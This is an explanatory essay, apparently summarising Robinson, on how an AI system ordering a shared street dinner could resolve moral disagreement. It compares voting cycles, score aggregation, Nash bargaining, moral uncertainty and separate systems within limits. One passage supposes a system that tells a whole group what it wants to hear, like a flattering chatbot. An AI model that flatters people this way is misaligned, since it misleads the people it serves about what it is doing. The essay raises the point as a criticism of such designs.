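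Robinson assumes that Emma and Fred disagree about a moral fact. She sets aside cases in which two people each speak truly relative to their own standards. She also says that if there are no facts about what morality requires, compromise may be the only approach that makes sense. Individual subjectivists believe in moral facts, but not in any that could settle a dispute between Ana and Ben when their codes differ. So they too would probably look for a compromise, and would then have to choose a method for reaching one.

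Suppose an AI system orders food for a monthly dinner on Ana and Ben's street, where Clara also lives. It can order one of three menus:

- P, a meal made from plants;
- Q, pork from a family farm;
- R, cheap factory-farmed sausages.

Ana wants to avoid harm to animals and ranks them P, Q, R. Ben likes good meat and ranks them Q, R, P. Clara thinks the street should spend as little as possible and give what it saves to charity. The sausages are cheapest and the farm pork costs most, so she ranks them R, P, Q.

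If the system holds a vote between each pair of menus, this happens:

| Vote | For the first | For the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | Ana, Clara | Ben | P |
| Q against R | Ana, Ben | Clara | Q |
| R against P | Ben, Clara | Ana | R |

Different majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Each neighbour's ranking is coherent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. Whichever menu the system orders, two of the three neighbours would have preferred the same alternative.

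It could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining menu. If it starts with P against Q, P wins but then loses to R, so the street gets R. If it starts with Q against R, the street gets P, and if it starts with R against P, the street gets Q. The menu left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides what everyone eats. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help either, because each menu gets three points.

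An objectivist who used majority voting would face the same circle, though she could still say that one menu is morally best. A subjectivist can only look for a tie-breaking method that all three neighbours accept.

A system also doesn't have to hold an actual vote. Robinson describes a 2018 proposal by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues for a system that learns people's ethical opinions and uses a voting method when they conflict. That would save time, but Robinson thinks many people would rightly be uneasy about a system built only to find decisions and rationalisations they were likely to accept. Such a system could tell a whole group of people what they want to hear, as a flattering chatbot does with one user.

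### How much does each person care?

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the family farm can't deliver this month and Clara is away, so the system has to choose between P and R for Ana and Ben. It asks them to score each menu:

| | P (plants) | R (sausages) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 |

The plants have the higher total. But the size of Ben's units is arbitrary. If we double his scale, he scores the sausages 16 and the plants 0, and the sausages now have the higher total, by 16 to 10. Doubling the scale doesn't change his preferences, just as measuring a room in feet instead of metres doesn't change its size.

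We can convert a room's measurements from feet to metres because both units measure length. To convert Ben's units into Ana's, we would have to know how much his preference matters compared with hers. We could compare how upset each would be, what each would give up to get their way, or how important the question is in each person's moral code. These tests can give different results. For example, Ben might be furious about the plants for an evening, while Ana might stay calm about the sausages but think about the pigs for years.

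The system could rescale everyone's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Ana and Ben would then tie. But this counts a mild preference for sausages as much as a horror of cruelty, as long as each is that person's strongest feeling about the options. The result also depends on which options we include. Suppose Ben would have scored the farm's pork 10, but nobody can order it. If we still use it as the top of his scale, the sausages get 0.8 and the plants win again.

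People have used scores of this kind for more serious choices. Robinson describes work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on kidney exchanges, where an algorithm matches donors with patients. They asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority and how to trade these off, then combined the answers into a single weight for each combination of characteristics. This has the advantage of making the trade-offs explicit rather than leaving them hidden in a programmer's choices. But a single weight hides disagreement among the people asked. Robinson quotes Seth Baum, who points out that society has no single aggregate ethical view, because different ways of combining people's opinions give different results, some of which could be catastrophic.

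### Bargaining instead of adding

Bargaining can avoid the problem of Ben's units. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement. We work out how much each side gains compared with having no agreement, multiply the gains, and choose the agreement with the largest product.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the system will order the plants for some share *p* of the dinners and the sausages for the rest. Without an agreement there is no dinner, which each scores 0. Ana's average score is 10*p* and Ben's is 8(1 − *p*). The product of their averages is 80*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half, so they alternate. If we double Ben's scale, the product becomes 160*p*(1 − *p*), which is still largest at one half, because doubling either person's scale doubles every product.

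The result now depends heavily on what each of them would get without an agreement. Suppose Ana can easily cook for her friends if the street dinner is cancelled, which she scores 4, while Ben has no kitchen and still gets 0. The product is then (10*p* − 4) × 8(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.7. Ana gets her menu seven times out of ten because she needs the dinner less. She averages 7 and Ben averages 2.4.

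Someone whose moral code says that people should keep the advantages they start with will find this acceptable, but someone who thinks need should count for more will say that the rule favors the wrong people. The rule also leaves out anyone who doesn't take part, including the pigs and, while she is away, Clara.

### Treating the disagreement as evidence

The system might instead treat Ana's and Ben's opinions as evidence about whether eating meat is really wrong. Robinson calls this an epistemic solution. In a common version, the system gives each moral view a probability and chooses the act with the highest expected moral value.

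Suppose the system assigns a 50% chance to ordering sausages being seriously wrong, with a badness of 10. If it isn't wrong, ordering plants spoils some people's evening, with a badness of 1. The expected badness is 5 for the sausages and 0.5 for the plants, so the system orders the plants. It would do so whenever the chance that sausages are seriously wrong was above one in eleven, so Ana could get her way even if the system assigned her view less than a 50% chance of being right.

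An individual subjectivist can't read the 50% as the probability that Ana's moral code is the true one, because individual subjectivism holds that no code is, so she will want to know what it is a probability of. The costs also need a common unit before a 10 on one moral view can be compared with a 1 on another, just as Ana's 10 and Ben's 8 did.

The method makes better sense when the uncertainty is about one person's own moral code. If Ben's advisor can't tell whether he would still approve of factory farming after learning more about it, the advisor could give each possibility a probability and advise him to be careful. Ben's present opinions, and perhaps those of people who usually react as he does, would then be evidence about his own code, which subjectivists believe exists.

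One argument for having the system look for objective moral truth, in case there is some, is that if there are no moral facts, it doesn't matter what the system does, so it loses nothing by assuming that there are. Robinson finds this unpersuasive because what we do might still matter in other ways, such as whether it is rational. A subjectivist can make the stronger reply that if moral facts depend on people's codes, what the system does matters by Ana's and Ben's codes, and searching for some further truth could lead it to ignore both of them.

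### Separate systems within shared limits

The neighbours could give up the shared dinner and let each person's system order that person's food, within limits that apply to everyone. Giubilini and Savulescu's filters would allow this, and it removes the need to rank Ana's values against Ben's at every meal. Fixed limits are also easier to predict than the results of a vote. Robinson quotes Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with the law, whose purpose is to give people a predictable setting in which to run their own lives, not necessarily to make society as good as possible.

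This arrangement may be good for Clara, but for Ana it is close to losing the argument. Her objection was about the pigs, and Ben's system can still buy as many sausages as he likes. She might accept it anyway if she expects to lose a vote.

Separate systems can also conflict. Ana's system might book the community hall for a vegan evening on the night Ben wants it for a barbecue. The systems need a rule for such conflicts, and the neighbours may disagree about the rule too.

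On individual subjectivism no method is morally neutral, but the methods differ in what they take for granted:

| Method | What the system needs to know | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | How each person ranks the options | Who may vote, that votes count equally, and how to break a tie or a circle |
| Adding scores | How strongly each person feels | That one person's units have a known worth in another's |
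| Bargaining | How strongly each person feels, and what each would have without an agreement | That people may keep the advantages they bring to the table |
| Treating disagreement as evidence | What each person believes, and how reliable they are | That there is a moral truth apart from the code of each person |
| Separate systems within limits | Each person's code | Which matters are a person's own business, and which limits bind everybody |

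Robinson thinks developers can't avoid such "morally risky design choices" and should choose whatever minimises moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how bad that would be. She thinks people who favour different methods might agree on this aim. A subjectivist has to ask whose code to measure the risk by. A system that might feed factory-farmed pork to a whole city every day is taking an enormous risk by Ana's code and almost none by Ben's.

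Some designs are bad by the moral code of everyone involved, however, and a subjectivist can reject those without a neutral standard. Robinson's example is a system that infers people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases. Ana, Ben and Clara would probably all prefer a system that asked them. Similarly, if the street's system could order a fourth menu that all three ranked last, it could rule that menu out without deciding whose values should prevail.
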